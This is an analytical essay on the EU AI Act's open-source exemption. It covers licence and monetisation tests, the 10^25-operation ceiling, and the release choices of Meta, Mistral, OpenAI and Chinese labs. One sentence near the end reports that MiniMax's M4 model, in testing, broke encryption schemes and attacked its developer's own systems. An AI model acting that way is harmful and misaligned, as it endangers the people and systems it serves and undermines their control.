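No official or scholarly estimate covers the cost of the three lifted duties alone. A study for the Commission put the cost of compliance at 17% of total investment in AI, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. But that study appeared in April 2021 with the first draft of the Act, which had no rules for general-purpose models. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates costs for developers of cutting-edge models under a later draft by the European Parliament, but it combines risk evaluations with documentation. The estimate of up to €400,000 used earlier also covers more than the three duties.

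As a rough estimate, suppose a small European developer needs four months of one employee's time to write both sets of documents, and another month in each of the next three years to update them. At €9,000 a month, this comes to €63,000. Perhaps a third of that work goes into information the developer has to publish anyway to qualify for the exemption, so the exemption saves about €42,000. A developer outside the EU might save another €30,000 over three years by not paying a representative.

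All of these inputs are guesses, but the estimated saving of €42,000 would have to be about six times as large to cover the €250,000 shortfall of the Nordic-language firm in the earlier example, even if that firm's model were large enough for the rules to apply. A saving of this size changes the decision only for developers who were already close to publishing.

*R*, the value of the relief, also includes avoiding delay and legal risk. The delay is probably short, because the Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Legal risk could matter more. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. A developer who saw a 1% chance of that fine for faulty documentation would pay up to €150,000 to avoid it, several times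 what the documentation costs. But a small firm is unlikely to face the maximum for a documentation error, and the Commission has promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach".

The saving is also smaller because exempt developers must still cooperate with the Commission, which can request information from any developer of a general-purpose model. They don't have to keep documentation ready, but they may have to answer many of the same questions later. A company that publishes some models and sells access to others, as OpenAI and Google do, also saves less because it needs staff and procedures for documenting its closed models anyway.

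### What the licence must allow and what must be public

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that omits any of these rights doesn't qualify. The developer can't charge for access, but it can verify users' identities for security reasons if it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. The licence can require users to credit the developer and to share modified versions under the same terms.

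The Commission gives four examples of terms that would disqualify a licence:

- users may run the model only for research or other non-commercial purposes;
- users may not redistribute the model or its components;
- users need an additional licence above a certain size, such as a number of monthly active users;
- users need a separate commercial licence for particular purposes.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably fail this test because of its separate terms for large hosting businesses.

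The guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions. In one paragraph, the Commission expects a licence to impose no restrictions on use except those on attribution and sharing terms. In another, it accepts terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as they are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular users. The Commission would probably accept a ban on using the model to develop weapons but reject a ban on using it to train a competing model. Many acceptable-use policies contain both kinds of term, and one unacceptable clause could disqualify the developer from the exemption.

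The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. This usage information must at least cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a downstream developer needs to build it into a product. The exemption does not require the developer to release training code, training data or evaluation results.

Some publishers may fail to meet even these modest conditions. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examines how publishers on the model-sharing site Hugging Face refer to the Act, and finds little reporting on compliance. It suggests that many publishers are relying on the exemption, often mistakenly, since earlier research found that fewer than half of the models on the site had a model card, the page where developers usually describe a model's uses and limits. Publishers who mention the Act often claim in a sentence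 or two that they comply, without explaining how, or pass responsibility to users. Many models on Hugging Face are probably too small, or too lightly adapted from someone else's model, for these duties to apply. But a publisher who wrongly claims the exemption for a large enough model risks a fine.

### What counts as earning money

The monetisation condition appears in Recital 103 but not in Article 53(2). The recital denies the exemption to developers who charge for a model or monetise it in other ways, "including through the provision of technical support or other services". Read literally, this rules out a business like Red Hat's. Three months before the Commission published its guidelines, Osborne advised developers that the exemptions should not apply to them if they monetised their models.

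The Commission settled on a narrower reading. Under the guidelines, a developer monetises a model if it

- offers the model free to academics but charges businesses or large users;
- makes users buy support, training or maintenance before they can get access;
- charges for a service without which the model would not work;
- provides the model only through its own platform, and either charges for access or shows paid advertisements.

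Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access also counts as earning money from a model, unless the developer uses the data only for security and gains nothing from it commercially. Sales between microenterprises, which EU law defines as firms with fewer than ten staff and low turnover, do not count.

A developer can still sell optional services alongside a free model, including support, plug-ins and premium versions with more advanced features. A premium version whose weights stay private would presumably need full documentation. The law firm Orrick says in *EU Commission* (2025) that the final guidelines contain more detail on licences and monetisation than the Commission's consultation draft.

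The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could follow the wording of the recital and rule that optional support counts as monetisation after all. Or it could give the recital little weight, because the article requires only a free and open-source licence and public information. Developers can reasonably rely on the guidelines for now, since the Commission will base its enforcement on them, but a firm that depends on income from support contracts takes some legal risk by doing so.

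### Four invented releases

Suppose four developers each publish a model that took 10^24 operations to train. All four publish the weights, the architecture and adequate usage information, and all but the third use the Apache 2.0 licence.

| Release | Under the guidelines | If Recital 103 is read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Free weights alone | Exempt | Exempt |
| Free weights plus optional paid hosting | Exempt | Probably not exempt |
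| Weights free only for non-commercial use | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Free weights, with support for sale | Exempt if the support is optional | Not exempt |

A developer that publishes free weights and nothing else qualifies on either reading, even if the release increases its sales of something unrelated, such as chips. It would lose the exemption if it required people to give their contact details before downloading and then used those details for marketing.

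The developer with paid hosting is in much the same position as Alibaba with its Qwen models. Anyone can download the weights and run them elsewhere, so the hosting is optional, and the Commission would not count it as monetisation. Recital 103, read literally, suggests the opposite, because it lists services provided "through a software platform" as a form of monetisation. If the developer kept the weights on its own servers and offered only paid access, it would not qualify for the exemption under either reading.

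Its licence disqualifies the non-commercial release from the exemption, even if the developer never sells a commercial licence. A university that chose a non-commercial licence to stop companies from profiting from its work would have to write the full documentation, while a company that allowed every use would not.

Paid support causes the most difficulty. If a user can download, run and fix the model without paying, the support is optional. If the published weights work badly without a configuration file that only paying customers can get, the Commission would probably treat the developer as charging for a service the model needs in order to work. The guidelines also rule out the compulsory support contract given earlier as an example of regulatory arbitrage.

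The Commission reads the monetisation condition much less strictly than the earlier comparison between the Nordic-language firm and the chip maker did. Under its reading, the Nordic-language firm could keep its €600,000 from hosting and support and still receive the relief, provided its customers were free to go elsewhere. But the relief is only €42,000, so publishing would still leave the firm €208,000 worse off than keeping the model closed.

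The condition still stops an exempt developer from charging large cloud companies that host its model, as Redis and Moonshot set out to do. A developer that expects a cloud company to take most of its hosting business may value the right to charge it far more than the saved paperwork. It would then publish under a restrictive licence and write the required documentation.

### The ceiling at 10^25 operations

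A model loses the whole exemption when it enters the systemic-risk category. The Act presumes a model belongs there once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total. At six operations per weight per token, a model with 100 billion weights reaches this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Osborne cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted 25 models above the threshold in February 2025.

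Developers in this category must carry out all the duties that the exemption would have lifted. They must also test their models adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and misuse. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it can learn this before training begins.

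This gives developers a reason to stay just below 10^25. If the additional duties cost €2 million over a model's life and the exemption is worth €70,000, crossing the threshold costs a closed model's developer €2 million and an open model's developer, who also loses the exemption, €2.07 million. On these figures, nearly all of the incentive to stay below the threshold comes from the systemic-risk duties, which apply to both open and closed models.

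The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk are formally the same whether a developer publishes the weights or sells access, but meeting them may cost more for an open model. The Commission expects developers to keep assessing and reducing risks throughout a model's life. Since the developer of an open model cannot patch or withdraw copies that other people hold, it may have to do more testing before release. The Act could therefore make publishing these models less attractive relative to selling access.

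The rules for counting operations can also let developers stay below the systemic-risk threshold without building a weaker model. Suppose a company trains a large model with 4 × 10^25 operations and uses it to generate training text for a smaller one, a form of distillation. Generating the text takes 3 × 10^24 operations, and training the smaller model takes 8 × 10^24. The company does not have to count the large model's training toward the smaller model's total. If it keeps the generated text private, that total is 1.1 × 10^25, which puts the smaller model in the systemic-risk category. If it publishes the text, it no longer has to count the operations used to generate it, and the total falls to 8 × 10^24. The smaller model can then qualify for the exemption, although it is just as capable.

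Whether this is arbitrage depends on which of the Act's aims it is judged against. Other developers gain a useful dataset, but the risk from the model stays the same. The Commission could still designate the smaller model as posing a systemic risk. It might also treat the two models as one, because it considers a developer's later work on the product of a large training run to be part of the same model's lifecycle.

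Developers can also estimate training compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30%, so a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold, could have used up to 1.17 × 10^25.

A developer whose model passes the threshold can ask the Commission to remove it from the category, but must show that it does not match the most advanced models. The Commission does not use a fixed level of capability for this comparison, so the standard rises as leading models improve. A university that trained a model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 2027 might have a good case, and would presumably regain the exemption if it won. However, it would have to carry out the full duties while it waited, and the Commission does not accept promises of better safeguards as grounds for leaving the category.

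Qiu and colleagues' formal model implies that the ceiling is in the wrong place, because the Act withdraws its relief from the developers who need the most pressure to open their models. Those developers would also gain the most from relief, because their duties are heaviest. But European lawmakers, unlike the regulator in the formal model, also considered safety. They explained in Recital 104 that transparency and an open licence are not enough to excuse the developer of a systemic-risk model from its duties.

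The ceiling probably keeps few of the strongest models closed, since saving even several million euros would cover little of the frontier developer's €465 million shortfall in the earlier example. The ceiling matters more to a public research institute or smaller company that would gladly give away a model just above 10^25 and for which €2 million is a lot of money.

### The dispute over what counts as open

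The Act's definition of openness is stricter than the one many AI companies use but looser than the one many researchers want. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be able to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose (*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, 2026), and that developers release the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it (*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, 2025). Qiu and colleagues note that Singapore's framework for generative AI goes further and expects an open-source developer to provide everything needed to retrain the model from scratch.

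Critics call it open-washing when a developer markets a model as open but withholds what people would need to examine it. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse brought this charge into the debate over the AI Act in 2024, when they warned against judging a model's openness by a single feature such as its licence. *MusGO* (2025) reports that some advocates of open data make the same complaint about the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, because it accepts a description of the training data in place of the data.

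The Act's exemption depends heavily on what a model's licence permits and much less on how much the developer discloses, even though lawmakers justified it partly on grounds of transparency. A developer that publishes weights under Apache 2.0, with a few pages on the architecture and how to use the model, gets the exemption. A developer that publishes its weights, code, full training data and every test result but forbids commercial use does not, although outsiders can learn far more about its model.

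The best defence of the Act's approach is that businesses and researchers benefit most from permission to use a model. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online community of people who run models on their own computers, finds that users judge openness by what they can do with a release, especially with its weights. It argues that partly open models can still support a good deal of downstream innovation. This supports the lawmakers' argument about research and growth, but does little to support their claim that publishing weights makes a model transparent enough for regulators.

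A stricter definition would exclude most open-weight models from the exemption. If the relief is worth only tens of thousands of euros, few developers would start withholding weights because they had lost it. Few would release their training data to keep it, either, since that could expose them to copyright claims. Most would probably publish the same weights as before and write the required documentation, so regulators would learn more with little loss of openness. The change would mainly hurt small developers with little money for paperwork, and lawmakers could protect them directly with an exemption based on size.

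### The 2026 amendments and the first months of enforcement

The EU's Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Article 53, including the exemption, unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Firms building high-risk systems on open models therefore have longer before they need the information that exempt developers do not have to provide.

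The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers whose models were on the European market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission did not name the recipients, and a request comes before any formal investigation. The questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*). The exemption does not cover the copyright duties or the safety duties for systemic-risk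 models, so this first round seems to have focused on duties where openness makes little legal difference.

The Commission can also order a developer to take a model off the market. Asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For open weights, such an order would affect only the official download page. For now, the AI Office prefers to talk to companies first and to use formal powers when talks fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

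Compliance with the training-content summary requirement, which still applies to open developers, has been patchy. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the Dublin research group AIAL graded 38 of the 39 summaries it had found by early August. Most received a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No developer had listed the specific websites it collected text from, although the template asks for them. These grades reflect AIAL's own reading of the law, and the AI Office may be more lenient. For exempt models, the summary is the main public record of training data that the Act still requires, so outsiders can learn very little about that data if the summary is vague.

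AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, even though DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others had recently released models. The obvious person to ask about a missing summary is the developer's authorised representative in the EU, but foreign developers whose open models qualify for the exemption do not have to appoint one. The Commission can still write to them abroad and fine them, but collecting the fine would be much harder if the company gives its model away and has no business in Europe.

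## Release choices at Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Chinese developers

If the EU exemption were worth much to large developers, they would drop licence terms that disqualify their models, at least for models below 10^25 training operations. Some have done so, but others have kept such terms or added new ones. Negotiators agreed the exemption in December 2023, and the duties it lifts took effect in August 2025. By then, most of these companies had established practices for what they publish.

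The table applies the Commission's tests to twelve releases. MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive software licences. The "Probably" entries are based on the assumption that the developer also published adequate information on the model's architecture and how to use it. The training figures are rough estimates from what developers reported. For models that use only part of their weights on each token, the estimates include only that part.

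| Release | Date | Licence | Could it qualify in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Probably |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Meta's own, with a user cap | No, and it took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Research and non-commercial use only | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | Alibaba's own, with a user cap | No, though it took only about 7.8 × 10^24 |
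| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | MIT | Probably (about 3.3 × 10^24 for its base model) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Meta's own, with a user cap | No, though it took only about 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Probably (about 4.8 × 10^24) |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | MIT plus a credit clause | Probably (about 3.0 × 10^24) |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Probably (about 3 × 10^24) |
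| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Moonshot's own, with separate terms for large hosts | Probably not |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Probably |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Meta's own, with commercial limits | Probably not |

### Meta

In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers, and copies leaked within about a week. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 under a licence that allowed commercial use. But any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Meta kept this clause through Llama 4.

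The cap gave Meta some bargaining power over the largest cloud companies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in July 2023 that companies reselling Llama through their clouds should pay Meta part of the revenue. A court filing unsealed in 2025 showed that Meta had revenue-sharing agreements with some of Llama's hosts, so Llama brought in some money directly, apart from any benefit to Meta's advertising business.

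Meta wrote the user cap into its licence five months before the AI Act's open-source exemption existed, so it can't have been weighing the cap against the exemption at that point. By April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, the Act was in force and Maverick's own training compute was well below the ceiling. Meta could have brought the model much closer to qualifying by changing the licence, but it kept the cap. Three months later, the Commission published guidelines that name user caps as disqualifying.

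The acceptable-use policy attached to Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) also withholds the rights to its image-processing models from people living in the EU and companies based there. They may still use other firms' products that contain the models, and Llama 4 has the same restriction. Meta had announced in July 2024 that it would keep such models out of the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Axios, which reported the decision, said Meta's concern was training on Europeans' data under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, not the AI Act. The GDPR has no exemption for publishing weights, so opening the models further would not have solved Meta's problem.

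A year later Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has all its duties under the Act and must show compliance in some other way. It has done so for at least one duty that the open-source exemption does not cover, which is to publish a summary of training content. In its summary for a later model, Muse Spark, Meta (2026) lists licensed material and public posts from Instagram and Facebook among the training data.

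*Life After Llama* describes how Meta turned away from open weights with Muse Spark, released in April 2026. In a 2024 essay defending open models, Zuckerberg had argued that publishing Llama cost Meta little because it did not sell access to models. By August 2026 Meta was selling access, charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Code, a coding agent that runs on Muse Spark 1.2, according to Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026). In the decision rule *B + R > S + K + L*, this raised *S*, the sales Meta would lose by releasing weights, from almost nothing to enough to weigh against release.

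Meta then resumed releasing weights, but selectively. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that runs on a single consumer graphics card (Davison 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence has none of Llama's restrictions, and Meta would have had to train it on about 55 trillion tokens to reach the EU ceiling, so it could probably qualify for the exemption. But Meta had other reasons to license it permissively. People can run a model this small at home, so Meta had little hosting revenue to protect. Zuckerberg also used the launch to press for changes to American policy on open weights (Scott 2026, *Meta (NASDAQ: META) Launches Muse Glimmer Model*).

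Meta released the larger Muse Spark Open in October with 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active for each token. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Seven hosting companies offered it on the first day. The reversal that Chen (2026) describes in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* is partial, because Meta is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it had not decided whether to publish the weights. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption would not cover a frontier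 model anyway.

Meta therefore removed the restrictions from the model with the least commercial value, kept some on a larger model, and withheld the weights of its best. A company unaware of the exemption might well have made the same choices.

### Mistral

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, argued through its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, that the AI Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it, made a similar case. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for developers of general-purpose models instead of binding duties. The final Act kept binding duties but exempted open models below the systemic-risk category from some of them.

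Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, under Apache 2.0 in September 2023. At the time, the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act also applied its duties for foundation models to open-source releases, so Mistral had no assurance of an exemption when it published the weights. It posted a download link for its next model, Mixtral 8x7B, on 8 December, the day negotiators finished their talks, so it must have trained the model before anyone knew the final terms.

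After the exemption was agreed, Mistral became less open for a while. It launched Mistral Large in February 2024 as a closed model, alongside a partnership with Microsoft. In May it published the weights of Codestral, a coding model, under a licence that ruled out commercial use, and in July it released Mistral Large 2 on similar terms. Businesses had to buy a licence to use these models. Under the Commission's later guidelines, such terms disqualify a model from the exemption. Giving up the exemption is a sensible trade for a company that relies on paid access and business contracts, because one corporate licence could easily be worth more than the paperwork the exemption saves.

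In January 2025 Mistral said it would return to Apache 2.0 for its general-purpose models and gradually stop using its research licence. The exemption would encourage this kind of change, and the announcement came six months before the duties began. It also came ten days after DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence. By then Mistral was competing for users with free Chinese models that had almost no conditions, which made it hard to persuade users to accept a research-only licence.

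Mistral's return to open releases was only partial. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0. A week later it released Devstral 2, a coding model, under a licence that excludes companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. It also continued to sell its Medium models without publishing the weights.

The exemption is probably worth less to Mistral than to most developers, because Mistral is based in the EU and has to document its closed models anyway. Its lobbying shows that it feared the cost of binding rules on models in general, but not that it would choose a licence to avoid the remaining paperwork on an open model.

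### OpenAI

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b under the Apache 2.0 licence on 5 August 2025. They were its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. OpenAI reported that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 3 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at 40% of their standard top speed. Even at full speed the total would be about 7.5 × 10^24, below the EU ceiling, although OpenAI would also have to count the operations used to generate any unpublished training text with larger models.

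So gpt-oss probably qualifies for the exemption, and OpenAI gave up very little by releasing it openly. OpenAI's income comes from subscriptions and paid access to its flagship models, and it launched GPT-5, a much stronger closed model, two days after gpt-oss. Customers who need to run a model on their own machines, such as hospitals with sensitive records, could not have bought GPT-5 for that purpose anyway.

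OpenAI's stated reasons for releasing model weights were unrelated to Europe. Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Reddit users that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In July he postponed the release for more safety tests, pointing out that nobody can take weights back. When the models came out, he said he wanted the world to build on American models that reflected democratic values.

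The dates offer some further evidence of how much the EU paperwork mattered to OpenAI. The company launched GPT-5, which no exemption covered, on 7 August, missing the Act's two-year grace period for existing models by less than a week. If the documentation duties had been a serious expense, one would expect OpenAI to have tried harder to release the model six days earlier, though perhaps it wasn't ready.

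### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, which paid for its early work, so it could give models away without first finding customers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that publishing research was more a cultural act than a commercial one. He said it earned respect and helped attract talented people, which is close to Lerner and Tirole's account of reputation, and that the lead a company gains by staying closed doesn't last. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 under its own licence, which restricted certain uses, and switched to MIT for R1 a month later. It also sells access to its models at low prices.

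Outside investment may change DeepSeek's position. The company reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026 (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). Investors who put in that much usually expect revenue, which would make giving away its best model more costly.

Alibaba's cloud business is the clearest complement to open weights. Zhang Ying's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba Cloud and built Qwen into its software for managing industrial products. Alibaba has loosened its licences over time. The first Qwen models, released in August 2023, required a separate licence for use above 100 million monthly users. In 2024 Alibaba moved most sizes to Apache 2.0 but kept the user threshold for its strongest open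 model, Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025 it released the whole Qwen3 family under Apache 2.0, including the largest model, but it has kept the top models in its Max series closed.

Moonshot, by contrast, made its licence terms stricter. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has an MIT licence with an added requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. The EU guidelines allow a licence to require credit, so K2 could probably qualify for the open-source exemption. A year later Moonshot required large hosts of Kimi K3 to negotiate separate terms, which probably disqualifies that model.

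A shortage of computing power helps to explain why Moonshot published K3. Scientific American reported that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because it could not serve them. A developer loses no sale when another firm hosts its model for a customer the developer would have had to turn away, and it can earn something from that customer if its licence lets it charge the host. Cheung and Wang (2026) make a similar argument about China as a whole in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. They argue that support for open weights offsets the country's lack of computing power and gives its chipmakers a model to optimise their hardware for.

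Competition also led companies that had preferred to keep their models closed to release weights. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, had kept its models private but later published the weights of some of its flagships, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. But some Chinese labs had begun keeping their newest weights private because they could not afford to train expensive models and then give them away, according to an April 2026 report by the newsletter ChinaTalk, cited in The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

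At least one Chinese developer, Tencent, has tried to avoid EU law through its licences. Several of those for its Hunyuan models grant no rights in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. If Tencent had mainly wanted to avoid the duties that the exemption lifts, it could have used an ordinary open-source licence. But open models are still subject to copyright duties, privacy law and liability, and a territorial exclusion is at least an attempt to avoid all of them together.

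### What Chinese law asks of open models

China's main rules for language models are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. A company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public falls outside the Measures, whether or not it publishes the weights.

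The Measures contain no open-source exemption. A developer that only posts weights may fall outside them, as may one that keeps a model for its own research, but a developer with a public chatbot has to comply however open its model is. Developers of open models still face some pressure to file them with regulators. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies building a public service on someone else's foundation model were to choose one that its developer had filed, so a developer that did not file would have lost Chinese business users. In 2024, two groups of Chinese scholars proposed draft statutes with lighter liability for free open-source AI, but the drafts had no legal force.

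Export law is now the more important constraint. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and that the options went as far as barring public release. The talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026)). Nine days after news of the meeting broke, President Xi Jinping gave a speech at a Shanghai conference in which he urged delegates to encourage open source and called for laws and early-warning systems to keep AI secure.

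On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies banned or restricted for export. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the bans would cover the core technology of two groups of systems: large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Models of any size trained on "important data", a less sensitive category in Chinese law, would need export permission.

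The draft treats different ways of reaching foreign customers very differently:

| Way of reaching foreign users | Treatment under the October 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or other hosted service | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Outside the controls |
| New open-source export of a listed technology | Registration, with simplified licensing |
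| Running a restricted model on servers abroad | Controlled, with simplified licensing for Chinese firms' own computing centres |

The commerce ministry told reporters that most AI technology would remain free to export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that exporters had to begin registering certain transfers on the day the draft came out. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

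Simplified licensing for open-source exports is the closest thing in Chinese rules to an open-source exemption. The EU imposes fewer requirements on developers who publish weights than on those who sell access. The Chinese draft would do nearly the opposite, requiring publishers of listed technology to register but not sellers of access. For a Chinese developer choosing between the two, registration would add to *K*, the cost of preparing a release, and the simplified procedure would only reduce that increase.

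The rule for technology that is already public may also encourage developers who expect strict final controls to publish before those controls arrive, since nobody will need a licence for what is already on the internet. The early registration requirement weakens that incentive.

DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first two leading companies to complete the registration, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The registration cleared them to release models openly and license them overseas, though *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models.

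Observers disagree about how far Beijing will go. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sees the draft as a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that people have predicted a forced closure since DeepSeek's R1, yet open releases have continued. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which basic models stay free, frontier models undergo a security review, and the most sensitive models never leave the country.

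Developers' recent behaviour looks most like the tiers. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that when MiniMax unveiled its M4 model in December 2026, it removed some capabilities from the public version and offered them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. In testing, M4 had broken published encryption schemes and attacked MiniMax's own systems, so the company had good reason for caution even without state pressure. At about the same time, DeepSeek published a policy that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

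European and Chinese rules may also give Chinese developers conflicting incentives. Zhang argues that promoting open weights heavily in Europe could hasten Chinese limits on exporting them, while staying out of Europe's voluntary codes means higher compliance costs there. If so, saving a few months of EU paperwork would matter very little compared with the risk of losing permission to publish weights at all.

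### Whether the exemption caused any release

The exemption could not have caused the early releases, because Llama 2, Mistral 7B and the first Qwen models all came out before negotiators had agreed on it. These releases established each company as a publisher of weights. A developer might have published weights in the hope of influencing the law, as Mistral perhaps did, but that differs from responding to an exemption already agreed.

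A restrictive licence suggests that a developer valued commercial terms more than the exemption only if the exemption was otherwise available. That is a reasonable reading of Llama 4 Maverick's licence, although Meta could not yet have read the Commission's guidelines. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open came out after the guidelines, so their developers could have known that the terms were a problem. But both models are large enough that they may have crossed 10^25 operations, in which case no licence would have qualified them for the exemption. At 42 billion active weights, Muse Spark Open would have crossed that threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for one of its Llama 4 models.

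Companies sometimes cited regulation when they made release decisions, but they cited laws other than the open-source exemptions. Meta blamed European privacy rules for its decision to withhold models. In June 2026, a day after the United States placed export controls on a closed Anthropic model, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as available across borders, according to an article in Lawfare. The controls involved no open-source exemption, but they very likely helped Z.ai by making downloadable weights more attractive to customers than a rival's restricted model.

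Alibaba's licence change is the best candidate for a real effect of the exemption. Between September 2024 and April 2025, Alibaba dropped the user cap from its strongest open model. Both that model and its successor were below the ceiling, but the cap had ruled out the earlier model, while the successor could probably qualify. The change also came just before the duties began. However, DeepSeek had released R1 without a user cap in the meantime, which gave Alibaba an obvious competitive reason to do the same. And when the Dublin group AIAL looked for training-content summaries in August 2026, it found none from Alibaba, though the exemption does not lift that duty. A company that rewrote its licence to satisfy the AI Act would probably have published the summary too.

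The most direct evidence that the exemption influenced a developer's choice of licence would be internal documents, such as a memo comparing two licences and estimating the compliance work saved. Without such documents, researchers could compare the licences of models below and above the 10^25 FLOP ceiling, before and after the duties began. Competition from DeepSeek should affect models on both sides of the ceiling, while the exemption should affect only those below it.

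Suppose the share of open-weight releases with a qualifying licence rose from 50% to 62% below the ceiling and from 30% to 38% above it. The exemption's apparent effect would be the difference between the two increases, or four percentage points. With 60 releases in each of the four groups, the margin of error would be about 25 points either way, far too wide to detect that effect. Detecting it would take around 2,300 releases per group, but Epoch AI counted only 25 models above the ceiling in February 2025, including closed ones. This comparison could therefore detect only a very large effect.

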